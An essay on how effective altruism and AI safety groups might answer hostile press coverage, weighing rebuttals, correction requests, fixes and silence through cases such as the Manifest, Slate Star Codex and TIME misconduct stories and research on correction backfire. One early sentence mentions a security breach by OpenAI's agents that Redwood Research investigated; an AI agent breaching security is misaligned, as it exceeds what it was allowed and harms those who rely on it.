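# How effective altruism and AI safety organizations should respond to hostile press coverage

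## The coverage and the four possible responses

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and reducing the risks from advanced AI was added later. AI safety organizations then grew up close to the movement: research nonprofits, think tanks, and programmes that place experts in government. Not everyone who works in them is an effective altruist, but EA-aligned donors supply much of their money.

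The largest of those donors is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more EA money than AI. CEA runs EA conferences and the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum.

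Reporters still have good reasons to be interested. A few very rich people fund a great deal of work, some of it meant to shape law. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that most of the well-funded AI policy groups then emerging in the capital had links to EA. The movement is also close to the companies it worries about. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such money depends on two stock-market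 listings. Reporters can fairly cover a watchdog whose budget may rise with the share price of the companies it investigates, even if its work is good.

Hostile coverage also draws on effective altruist ideas, such as taking seriously the welfare of shrimp and the moral claims of people who do not exist yet. Another subject is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist in the world before prosecutors charged him with fraud.

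### The main stories

- February 2021: The New York Times published a critical article on Slate Star Codex, a blog with many readers in technology and EA, whose author had deleted it the previous June because, as Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* recounts, the paper meant to reveal his identity.
- November 2022: FTX collapsed, and months of stories followed about what EA leaders had known of Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted a year later.
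- February 2023: TIME reported the accounts of seven women connected to EA who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault.
- March 2023: In Bloomberg Businessweek, Huet (2023), in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*, placed EA in a wider web of tech-industry thinking, money, group living and alleged abuse.
- October 2023: Politico reported on AI fellows whom Open Philanthropy was paying to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, many of them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a story that Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, retold as one of covert influence.
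- June 2024: The Guardian reported that Manifest, a conference on prediction markets held at a venue with EA backing, had billed speakers whose writing on race and eugenics had drawn protests.
- September 2026 onward: US officials attacked EA by name, beginning with a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism", in what Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described as an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

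Favorable articles about EA ran throughout the same years. *Effective altruism in the media*, the EA Forum's running list of coverage, records that TIME put EA on its cover in August 2022, six months before the magazine published the women's accounts.

In autumn 2026, criticism also came from outside the administration and its allies. In the New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the Silicon Valley elite took up EA because it excused the hoarding of wealth. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), traced EA's funding and found that it went to other effective altruists. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that EA is too entangled with American AI companies to hold them back, which is nearly the opposite of the administration's complaint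 that it would. If an organization issued a statement that reassured either Williams or the administration, the other could quote it as support for their own complaint.

### Three kinds of charge

An error of fact, such as a wrong sum, date, job title or building owner, is a statement that a document or a phone call can disprove.

A true report of a real fault describes something the organization did, or failed to do, and should correct. The fault exists even if the reporter is careless or hostile, or got other things wrong in the same article.

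Framing is the overall picture a story gives through its choice and arrangement of facts, and it can mislead even when each fact is true. For example, in a comment reprinted in *More on Slate Star Codex* (2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that the Times article on Slate Star Codex made no false statements but objected that it "constantly insinuates nefarious beliefs and motives" through its wording and omissions.

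Framing and disagreement about values overlap, and they call for similar handling because a fact check can't settle either. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 accused EA of putting "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do spend money on shrimp, and a critic may know exactly why and still think it wrong. Robinson says that EA's ideas are strange enough that people "genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", but not all critics do. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026) goes further and attributes the attacks to ignorance. That is a poor description of someone like Williams, who objects to particular ties and particular views about the future. An organization that treats every opponent as confused will keep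 explaining its views to people who already understand them.

The Guardian's Manifest story contained all three kinds of charge. It wrongly called Manifund, a grantmaking platform, a prediction market. It also reported who the speakers were. The organizers confirmed they had known that some guests held views "considered controversial", and a number of effective altruists thought inviting them was a real mistake. The headline, "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties", conflated a bankruptcy claim against the venue's owner with the guest list of a client who had rented the venue. Someone who corrected only the Manifund error would have been right but would not have addressed the concerns about the speakers.

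An organization should first separate the story into individual claims. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the Slate Star Codex dispute, counted about half a dozen separate questions that people were arguing over as if they were one, including whether the newspaper should have revealed the blogger's name and whether it had misrepresented what he wrote. The organization should write out each claim as its own sentence, including those in the headline and photo captions, and mark it as false, as true and a fault, or as a matter of framing and values. Some claims will not fit the label that first seems right. Jacobin's headline sounds like a jibe, but grant records could show whether a growing share of EA money goes to EA organizations.

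The organization won't yet be able to judge some claims, especially when a story withholds names to protect its sources. Those claims need a fourth mark, "not known", and an inquiry before anyone speaks about them in public.

### The four responses

To rebut is to publish a statement that disputes the story's facts or framing. The statement makes the organization's account available to people who have read the story or will hear about it. *Statement on New York Times Article* is an example. Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, published it to give his side to readers who arrived from the Times. The organization controls every word of a rebuttal and needs nobody's permission to publish it, but readers discount it for that reason.

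An organization can seek a correction by asking the outlet to change the story or add a note to it. The purpose is to fix the record that later reporters will consult and copy. A correction carries more weight than a rebuttal because the outlet is admitting an error against its own interest. But an editor will want a specific false statement and proof that it is false, so asking for a correction is nearly useless when the objection is to the story's framing.

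Fixing means changing what the story exposed, for example by barring someone from events, rewriting a complaints procedure, returning money or disclosing who pays for a programme. A fix is meant to help the people the fault has harmed or could harm, and it is worth making even if no reader hears of it. An organization can also use a fix to dodge the question, by changing something easy and leaving the real fault in place.

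Letting a story fade means saying nothing in public and waiting. The aim is to avoid prolonging the coverage or spreading the accusation to people who had not heard it. The organization can still write to its staff and fix whatever was wrong.

An organization can combine these responses, and usually needs to when a story makes several kinds of charge. It might send the editor proof that a figure is wrong, announce a change to a practice the story rightly criticized, and leave the headline alone. It cannot both rebut a claim and let that claim fade. Order also matters, because a denial issued on the morning of publication, before anyone has looked into the facts, may have to be withdrawn a week later, which would give reporters a new story.

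### Who is reading the reply

At least five groups read what an organization says after a hostile story, and they want different things from it.

Funders want to know whether more coverage is coming and whether it will name them. A detailed response suits them, and organizations can send much of it privately.

Staff have to answer questions from friends, family and sometimes reporters. Within days of the FTX collapse, someone asked on the EA Forum what to do if a journalist got in touch about it. Staff will also notice if a public statement is more flattering than what they have seen at work, and one of them may become a source for the next story.

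When a story is about misconduct, possible victims are the most important readers of the organization's reply. Several of the women who spoke to TIME said the community's response to their allegations upset them as much as the misconduct itself. Someone deciding whether to report an incident will take the reply as a sign of how the organization would treat her. A point-by-point rebuttal of an accuser's account might satisfy a nervous funder but persuade a victim to keep quiet.

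Government partners, such as a Senate office that hosts a fellow, mostly want to stay out of the news. A loud defence of the programme can embarrass them as much as the original article did. They also care about whom they are associated with. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and President Trump, White House officials advised against it, and one of them told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

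Public opinion is the hardest to gauge. Singer cites an Economist report that EA has majority support among people familiar with its tenets, which excludes those who know it only from headlines. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and they observe that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. This is some evidence that the attacks have not stopped people from worrying about AI, but we can infer little from it about what those people now think of effective altruists.

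Anthropic's handling of the subject shows how these audiences want different responses. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she does not "identify with that terminology", meaning effective altruism, and her brother has also said he is not a member. This distancing makes sense for a company courting investors and a hostile White House. But it can look evasive to a reporter who knows about her marriage to Karnofsky, or who remembers how many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had EA ties, and it does nothing to help effective altruists.

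### A movement without a spokesperson

A company under attack can agree on one statement and have one person deliver it, but EA has no leader or official spokesperson. CEA supports the movement without directing it. EA has no membership roll either, and according to TIME, anybody who wants to can call themselves an EA. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP in eNCA's report that this is a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

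Silence also leaves other people to give the movement's side. *Effective altruism in the media* lists replies to the press, mostly by individuals posting under their own names, such as John Halstead's letter to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2022 and Ben West's comments on a TIME article about FTX the following March. CEA offers advice on talking to journalists, but nobody is obliged to take it, and one person's comment can be reported as the movement's answer. One of the women in TIME's story about EA's treatment of women had first posted about the subject on a forum, where a commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people. TIME printed the remark as evidence of how effective altruists respond.

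A joint statement would also be difficult because the organizations do not want to say the same thing. Singer's defence in October 2026 opened with President Trump's approval rating, which Horizon, which places fellows in federal offices, could hardly have signed. Earlier that month, Olvera (2026) noted in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that much of the movement was not speaking up, and told readers that many of its members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. Saying this is useful for a global health charity, but a group whose staff think catastrophe is likely would be giving up its reason to exist.

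Nobody could carry out a joint promise to fix something either, because no office can expel a person from effective altruism or audit every group house and donor that uses the name. Each organization can answer only for what it runs: CEA for its conferences and the misconduct reports its Community Health team receives, Horizon for its fellows, and Coefficient Giving for its grants.

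## Rebuttal, correction or silence

### Before the story runs

An organization usually makes its first choice when a reporter asks for an interview, before there is a story. For years CEA mostly advised caution in talking to journalists, and some effective altruists were warier still. When *Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022) questioned this caution on the Forum, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the venue where Manifest later took place, Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that "don't talk to journalists" was a healthy norm, much like not smoking. He said almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the past decade regretted it. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, had the opposite experience. He had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years, turned none away, and thought every resulting piece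 did more good than harm. But he mostly talked about causes he considered easy to explain, in countries where few people had heard of EA, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Neither man can know how the articles would have turned out without the interviews. The same thread contains a dispute about an Economist reporter who wanted to visit the EA Hotel, a guesthouse in Blackpool that gave effective altruists free lodging. Holly Morgan, who was running retreats there, told him that the hotel couldn't take visitors. He came anyway, and the residents turned him away at the door. He still wrote the article, reporting that none of them had been keen to talk and ending with a neighbouring hotelier swearing about the noise. Arepo thinks the refusal made the article worse. Morgan, who disputes parts of Arepo's account, says she doesn't know whether she was right to refuse.

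Another commenter had answered a reporter's question about whether opera outreach matters more than malaria nets. The reporter quoted her accurately, but she felt she sounded stupid because she'd had to think too fast. Forum users recommend answering in writing mainly to avoid this problem. Several made that recommendation under *Media attention on EA (again)*, which a CEA staff member posted after FTX collapsed. They suggest asking for the questions by email, without promising to answer all of them. The organization can then check its facts, ask a lawyer if there is a court case, and keep a record of exactly what it told the reporter.

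A journalist in an earlier Forum discussion argued against answering reporters by email, saying that emailed answers make dull quotes and that reporters find it harder to ignore guidance from someone they've met. That is good advice when a reporter is new to the subject and wants to understand it, but written answers are safer when the reporter is asking about specific allegations.

Anyone who speaks to a reporter should agree on the terms first. "On the record" means the reporter can quote and name you, "background" usually means they can use what you said without naming you, and "off the record" means they can't publish it. One commenter would also record the call, which in some places requires everyone's consent. He would demand approval of his quotes too, though he expected most journalists to refuse. Another commenter thought he overstated the danger, since reporters at established papers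 have a lot to lose by breaking their word. Forum posts are already on the record, and Forbes quoted one within days of the FTX collapse.

Proof is the most useful thing to send a reporter. An organization should ask which factual claims about it the story will contain, and reply to each with a document such as a grant agreement or a property record. It should admit any true claims in the same email, because the reporter may already have the evidence. Somebody also has to watch the inbox for requests for comment. The Guardian's reporters wrote in the Manifest story that Habryka hadn't responded to one, but he says he never received it.

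### Asking for a correction

A correction request should be short. It should quote the false sentence exactly, attach the document that disproves it, and propose new wording. For the Guardian's error about Manifund, an organizer could have quoted "Manifold is a startup that runs Manifund, a prediction market", linked to Manifund's homepage, and asked the paper to call Manifund an independent grant programme. The request should go to both the reporter and the corrections desk. If the paper refuses, the organization can publish the request so readers can check the proof themselves.

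Complaints about tone belong in a separate letter, if anywhere, because no document can prove that a reporter chose an unkind verb. An editor who agreed would also have to rewrite the article.

The Guardian dispute shows that asking for corrections can work. According to Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), an attendee's angry defence of the event, Habryka listed four errors on Twitter besides the one about Manifund. He said that no FTX money had helped buy the venue, that he wasn't the registered agent of the company that owned it, that the reporters had named the wrong parent organization for that company, and that nobody had emailed him for comment. Many people immediately told the reporters, their editor and the paper about the errors, but Quillette complains that the corrections took nearly two days.

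Company records could settle two of those points. The claim about money was harder to settle because the reporters had taken it from a lawsuit. FTX's bankruptcy estate alleged that the FTX Foundation had lent $1 million towards the deposit on the venue and had never been repaid. A newspaper can report what a lawsuit alleges, even if the defendant denies it, but Habryka could fairly ask for clear attribution and space for his denial. The Guardian added the denial but kept its headline about "a group with racist ties". One Forum reader found the denial in the tenth paragraph and Habryka's evidence only around the fiftieth.

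None of this addressed the guest list. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, written by an attendee, called some of the Guardian's descriptions unfair but agreed that the event had "platformed a lot of problematic people". Austin Chen, one of the organizers, answered that charge in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024). He listed all 57 featured speakers so that readers could judge the proportion for themselves, and took responsibility for inviting most of the guests. He also said that the organizers had worried months earlier about inviting too many controversial people, and that he could have done more to balance them.

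Chen's reply was more candid than most, but it didn't end the argument. In the comments, a professional forecaster said he stayed away from Manifest because of guests like the writer Richard Hanania. The forecaster misdescribed one of Hanania's essays and apologized after other users corrected him, but he still didn't want to attend an event with Hanania.

### Rebutting a frame

Alexander's dispute with the New York Times was nearly all about framing. His statement answered four of the paper's claims and granted that three were in some sense true. The Times had written that he "aligned himself with Charles Murray", who proposed a link between race and IQ. He had agreed with Murray, but about a basic income, in a post on poverty. He had compared some feminists to Voldemort, but he meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying, and he had since crossed out the line. On his links to right-wing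 figures in Silicon Valley, he said he had once exchanged about two sentences with the investor Peter Thiel at a party. He flatly denied the fourth claim, that he was a bad ally to women in tech.

The Murray sentence might have been worth a correction request. Adding "on a basic income" would have been a small change, with the post itself as proof, and would have removed most of the insinuation. Organizations can turn some complaints about framing into a similar request for one missing fact. In his statement, Alexander didn't ask for any change. He expected far more people to read the article than his reply, but wrote that he was answering so that nobody would take his silence as "evidence of guilt".

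He also accused the Times of retaliating for his protest the previous year, when he deleted his blog and 513,000 people read the notice he put in its place. His evidence was that people "in the know" had warned him. An open-minded reader coming from the Times could check what he had written about Murray but not the editors' motives, and the accusation probably made his statement less persuasive to that reader. The protest gave him some months, in which he left his job and took steps to improve his safety, but it also made him much more newsworthy.

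No rebuttal could have settled some of the disagreement. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) took the article's thesis to be that rationalism, the movement around Alexander's blog, is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in the sense that some people who are taught to think for themselves will think bad things, but he thought the benefit was worth the risk.

### CEA's case for not answering

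In spring 2022, several EA organizations were preparing for more press attention with help from a communications firm. A CEA staff member explained on the Forum that organizations were unlikely to write "No, X isn't true; actually Y is true" and would instead write about why Y matters. For example, if a columnist claimed that effective altruists had given up on the poor, an organization following this advice would publish an article about malaria nets without mentioning the column. Individuals who disliked an article were told that it might be best not to respond, to avoid "fanning the flames", and to link to a source if they did respond.

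Arepo objected that CEA's caution about the press had no research behind it. If the people who like a movement keep quiet, its critics will supply most of the coverage. Another commenter pointed out that in July 2022 the top Google result for "longtermism", the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, was a hostile essay. Relying on a few approved spokespeople also made the whole movement's reputation depend on theirs. Most of the publicity had centred on MacAskill and Ord, and Bankman-Fried had been one of the few others encouraged to talk to the press. A handful of people can't answer everything, either. In October 2023 a Forum user began writing his own replies to weak newspaper criticism because nobody else was doing it, and learned in the comments that most reporters never contacted CEA before publishing.

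Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, disagreed with much of this. He said CEA had mainly avoided the press between 2017 and 2019, and that coverage had grown dramatically since. He suspected the publicity for MacAskill's book in summer 2022 had made the FTX stories worse, because EA was fresh in reporters' minds.

Todd's argument is a good reason not to seek publicity, but a weaker reason to leave a false accusation unanswered once people have read it, especially if it keeps appearing in search results. By 2026 CEA itself was speaking to the press more openly.

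### What experiments on corrections found

The advice not to repeat a misconception comes from a worry that corrections can backfire. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best-known experiment, in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler showed people a mock news article implying that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Some versions included an authoritative correction. Conservatives who read the correction believed the claim more strongly than conservatives who didn't.

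That experiment was about political loyalty, but CEA's rule depends on a different mechanism, familiarity. To deny a claim you have to repeat it, and people may later remember the claim and forget the denial. The evidence for this effect was always thin. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020), the only clear demonstration was an unpublished study of a flyer on flu vaccine myths. The paper tested the case where the danger should be greatest, when people first hear a false claim from its correction.

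The researchers chose six false claims and six true ones that almost nobody had heard before. One group read only the fact-checks, which repeated each claim and marked it true or false. A control group read nothing. A week later, they asked both groups questions that tested whether people believed the false claims, without stating those claims. The table gives the average scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more reliance on the false claims.

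| Experiment | People in the whole experiment | Read nothing | Read only the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 939 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 408 | 5.11 | 4.74 |

The first experiment found a small backfire. The second, which was much larger, found none, and in the third the correction helped. Participants in the third experiment who had to memorize dot patterns while reading got no benefit from the correction, but it didn't hurt either. Taken together, the scores were about nine times more likely if there is no backfire than if there is one. The bad news for anyone writing a rebuttal is that in the second experiment, the correction helped people who were tested immediately, but the benefit was gone a week later.

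Other research also casts doubt on the backfire effect. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed the backfire literature in 2020. According to *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, they suggested that some backfires could be measurement error, since most of the studies that found one had measured belief with a single question. They also suspected that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson failed to reproduce a 2017 backfire result about vaccines in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023).

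One older study comes close to testing CEA's rule. Cameron and colleagues, whose work the 2020 paper describes, compared flu vaccine messages that gave only the facts with messages that also repeated the myths. All of them reduced misconceptions, but the facts-only message did worst. So writing "Y" and leaving out "X" is probably less effective than writing "X is false, and here is what happened." Repeating the claim once is enough, though, and Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick warn that repeating a hostile frame may do more damage than repeating a false fact. An organization repeats such a frame when it announces that it is not a cult.

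*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) provides a better argument for CEA's caution. The researchers gave people short news reports that denied something the readers hadn't heard alleged, such as a football club's chairman explaining that a star player's absence wasn't due to a failed drug test. In two experiments the denials didn't backfire, even after a week. A third experiment used two denials that readers tended to distrust and two that they didn't. When people answered in their own words, the distrusted denials made them rely more on the denied claim. One participant reasoned that if officials were denying that a sports arena had caused a budget deficit, the arena was probably the cause. The effect didn't appear on rating scales, so the evidence is mixed.

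An organization accused of wrongdoing is in the same position as the chairman, so getting a correction from the newspaper is worth days of work, even though a rebuttal takes only an hour. For the same reason, a rebuttal should rely on documents that other people produced.

An organization can't learn from these experiments how a rebuttal will affect its reputation. The participants read trivia or invented news in which they had no stake, and nobody asked whether they would now give the organization money, work there or trust it with a complaint. A reader could accept that the Guardian was wrong about who owned a building and think no better of the people inside it. The researchers also decided who read each correction, whereas in real life a reply can attract readers or start another round of stories. Researchers have begun testing fact-checks around real events, but this is difficult. *Assessing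 How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) recruited 1,500 people in three countries for surveys before and after the 2024 Olympics, and had 606 left for its analysis of backfire.

### Counting who the reply reaches

An invented example shows why a rebuttal's reach matters. Suppose 100,000 people read a story and 30% of them believe a false claim in it. The organization's rebuttal reaches 10,000 of those readers, including 3,000 who believe the claim, and convinces half of these believers that it is false. That removes 1,500 believers. But the rebuttal also reaches 20,000 people who never saw the story, and 5% of them come to believe the claim, which adds 1,000. The net result is 500 fewer believers. If the rebuttal reached 30,000 new people instead, it would add 1,500 believers, as many as it removed.

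The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. The 2020 experiments suggest that it could be close to zero when readers have no reason to distrust the source. In that case, the rebuttal helps however far it spreads. If readers do distrust the organization, Prike and colleagues give some reason to think the figure may be higher. The assumption that the rebuttal halves belief is probably optimistic too, because the effects of corrections fade quickly.

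Now suppose that 40 of the original readers are people whose decisions matter a great deal to the organization, such as its main funders, the heads of partner offices and people considering a job offer. If they are typical readers, 12 of them believe the claim. The public rebuttal reaches four of the 40 and changes fewer than one mind on average. An equally persuasive note sent directly to all 40 changes six minds and doesn't spread the claim to anyone new. The note may well be more persuasive than the rebuttal, because the organization can attach confidential documents and answer each person's questions.

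Any of the 40 recipients might forward the note to a reporter, so it should contain nothing the organization would be embarrassed to see in print. The note also can't reach people the organization doesn't know about, such as someone who looks up the organization a year later before applying for a job. For them, the organization can put a short, dated statement with its evidence on its own website, without advertising it.

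## When the story reports misconduct

### The allegations

For its February 2023 story about the seven women, TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Many of the women spoke on condition of anonymity, and many asked the magazine not to name the men either, because a few people and organizations control the jobs they might want. TIME corroborated the accounts with others involved, people the women had spoken to shortly afterwards, and documents from the time.

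The allegations varied in seriousness. One woman said a much older man had recruited her into his polyamorous relationship while she was in college. Another alleged that a man had attempted a sexual act on her while she slept. A third said an influential man who steered promising students towards sought-after jobs had arranged for her to fly to the UK for an interview and stay in his home, where he greeted her with a sexual remark.

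The longest account concerned a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. A woman accused one of its two leaders, her former boyfriend, of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. Both women said the residents then turned on the co-leader. An informal mediator advised both leaders to resign, although nobody had accused the co-leader of sexual misconduct. The man denied both women's allegations and said his co-leader was using them to control the house.

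The women also blamed EA's culture, which they said let people excuse misconduct because it was heavily male, mixed work with romance, had a polyamorous subculture and overlapped with the rationalist movement. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA, told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years. She questioned whether EA itself was to blame for a problem found throughout society.

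Huet's Bloomberg article, published in March, drew on interviews with eight women from the overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five said men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. One said she lost job offers and speaking invitations after she confronted a prominent AI researcher. Bloomberg also reported that in 2018 the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, circulated a summary that largely cleared a volunteer of earlier claims against him. After an outcry, the center apologized for its "terribly inadequate" response and banned him. At least two women spoke to both outlets, so adding the outlets' totals together would count some women twice.

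### The first replies

Wise replied on the EA Forum for the Community Health team. She wrote that the article "doesn't accurately convey" how the team reacts to such behaviour, and that the team hadn't been given a chance to explain what it had already done. She sorted the incidents into those where the team had acted years ago, those where it had offered help and received no answer, and those it hadn't known about. She also emailed TIME, which added a statement from her to the article. This statement was the better reply because it started with the allegations rather than the team's reputation. She called the allegations horrifying and promised to investigate the cases that were new to her team.

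Her colleague Catherine Low then went through the article case by case. One accused man resembled someone CEA had banned from its events almost five years earlier. CEA had also decided, about a year before the article, to stop admitting the male leader of the San Francisco house. The team didn't recognize two of the accounts. This was useful, but Low couldn't name the men or repeat what women had told the team in confidence, and she was sometimes guessing which man the magazine meant. Her only comment on the job interview was that the team hoped to say more the following week.

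Other effective altruists disputed the article itself. A writer with a large online following argued on the Forum that readers were too ready to believe it. She wrote that people had spread false stories about her for years, including one about a game at her parties in which guests took unidentified drugs. She thought any visible and unusual group would attract accusers who put the worst interpretation on everything, and that a reporter would find them. She objected to loaded wording, such as "recruited" where "asked out" would have done, and to anonymity that made claims hard to check. She wasn't reassured when several people agreed, because a group had agreed on false claims about her. She guessed that if she could have watched the incidents, she would have cleared the accused in about 80% of them.

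One user replied that the article was broadly right even if some anecdotes were weak, since men controlled most of the money and jobs, and professional relationships in EA were often complicated. The writer's 80% figure was a guess from her own experience, which is a good reason to check each claim but isn't evidence about what happened to these seven women. She was right that the article left out some bans, as Low's list showed.

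A Danish organizer who was about to run a workshop for talented high-school students asked on the Forum what to tell the academy hosting it. One user suggested explaining that most movements have had such problems. The organizer answered that if he were in the academy's position, a reply like that would end the conversation. Another user advised telling the academy that the article contained no trustworthy information. A third user called that advice completely inappropriate.

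### The case the team already knew about

CEA was then part of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities in the UK and the US. Later in February, the UK charity's board identified the man in the job interview story as one of its members, Owen Cotton-Barratt. In the board's statement, Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that he had resigned on 11 February and that they were commissioning a law firm to investigate his behaviour and the Community Health team's response. His account differed from the magazine's in scope and emphasis, but he agreed that he had made significant mistakes.

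Wise had known about the incident since 2021, when the woman told her. She said in the comments that she had talked to Cotton-Barratt about power dynamics and alerted several of his colleagues. The researchers he mentored had also received an email inviting them to bring her any concerns. The woman had thanked her. But Wise was his friend, and she did not tell the full boards until 3 February 2023, after the article came out. When a Forum user asked whether anyone would have investigated him without the article, she said she hoped she would eventually have seen that there was more to do, but "it's possible I wouldn't have recognized this".

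Wise therefore published her defence of the team around the time she told the boards that the article described one of their members. She couldn't have named him that day, and nothing she wrote was a lie. But her three categories didn't cover cases the team had known about and handled badly, and there was at least one. If she had written only that the team was reviewing every incident and that outsiders would check the team's work, the board's announcement would have confirmed her statement instead of undermining it.

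### What the investigation found

The law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager and several women, and read messages from the time. EV published the boards' conclusions in 2024. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed romantic or sexual interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, which upset several of them. In at least one case, he had kept trying to contact a woman after she asked him to stop. Some of the incidents happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate.

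The boards banned him from EV's events, jobs and coworking spaces for two years after his resignation, and required him to take training on sexual misconduct before returning. He replied that the findings gave a broadly accurate first impression and that his actions had been wrong and harmful, but that the finding about repeated contact confused him.

The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important mistakes, none of them intentional. The team had no formal way to hand a case to someone else when the caseworker was a friend of the accused, and no clear policy on when to tell the boards. Few people could check Wise's decisions. The boards decided against firing or suspending staff. They ordered written policies on conflicts of interest and escalation, and began asking Community Health about candidates before appointing them to the boards.

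Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, because several interviewees had asked for anonymity. EV admitted that this left gaps in its reasoning and told readers to give the findings less weight than they would with all the details. Cotton-Barratt's acquaintances filled some of the gaps with their own impressions of him. One wrote that he didn't fit the pattern of a manipulative abuser. Another user answered that a skilled manipulator would make an equally good impression on male colleagues. An organization should keep such character references out of its statements.

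CEA updated its anti-harassment policy after this case, but a second failure followed. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), a former employee, Frances, wrote that in November 2024 a colleague had sent five people at CEA a document that described her being raped and speculated about her mental health. The rape was unconnected with her work. Robinson, CEA's chief executive, was one of the five. At least 11 people eventually had access to the document, at an organization of about 50. For nine months, none of them treated it as harassment, and Frances learned of it only because a recipient told her informally.

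Frances complained in August 2025, and outside lawyers found that the document was harassment. CEA still expected her to work in the same office as its author, and suggested "designated walking paths" to keep them apart. She resigned and appealed. A second investigator found sexual harassment under UK law and concluded that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it, though he saw no evidence that managers had knowingly ignored it. CEA then began a process that ended in the colleague's resignation, apologized to Frances in writing, hired an experienced HR manager and reached a settlement that left her free to speak.

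Robinson apologized publicly four days after Frances posted her account. He explained that staff had focused on the document's complaint about a colleague and so had missed what was wrong with the document itself. Frances called this explanation "completely illogical", and one commenter would have preferred a shorter apology without it. Robinson told readers something about how the failure happened, but not why the colleague had left only after the appeal, which was what Frances and others most wanted to know.

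### Fairness to the accused and to the movement

Neither article showed that misconduct is more common in EA than elsewhere. To show that, a reporter would need the number of incidents, the number of people at risk, and the same figures for a group of similar age and sex ratio. People in EA tend to be young, and more than 70% are male, which might raise the rate of misconduct in any community. The 20 complaints a year that Wise received ranged from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations, and included only what people chose to tell her. More than 6,000 people attended EA's main conferences in 2022, and a movement of that size could probably produce seven true accounts of misconduct even if it were safer than average.

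An organization can fairly point this out, but it can't claim that EA is no worse than anywhere else, as some Forum users did, because that is also a claim about rates. Many women never report misconduct. One of them, who had spent seven years in a male-dominated part of EA, wrote on the Forum that she had at first doubted her own reading of ambiguous invitations. Later, a few men controlled the workspace and funding she needed, and one or more of them had asked her out. Her career suffered, but she thought no single man had clearly broken a rule, so the Community Health team had nobody to ban.

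Rates can't settle an individual case either. A resident of the San Francisco house reasoned that if 1–10% of people have committed sexual assault, the other residents had a 27–96% chance of living with someone who had done something horrible. The arithmetic is right for a household of about 31 people, but it doesn't show whether this man did what the two women alleged.

Organizations also owe accuracy to people accused of misconduct. Wise preferred to restrict people privately, which would protect others while doing less damage to someone's reputation if the accusation was mistaken. This is defensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to see whether the team has done anything. Publishing the total number of restrictions would help. One Forum user was reassured to learn that CEA had excluded at least four people from events because of the previous year's reports of sexual assault.

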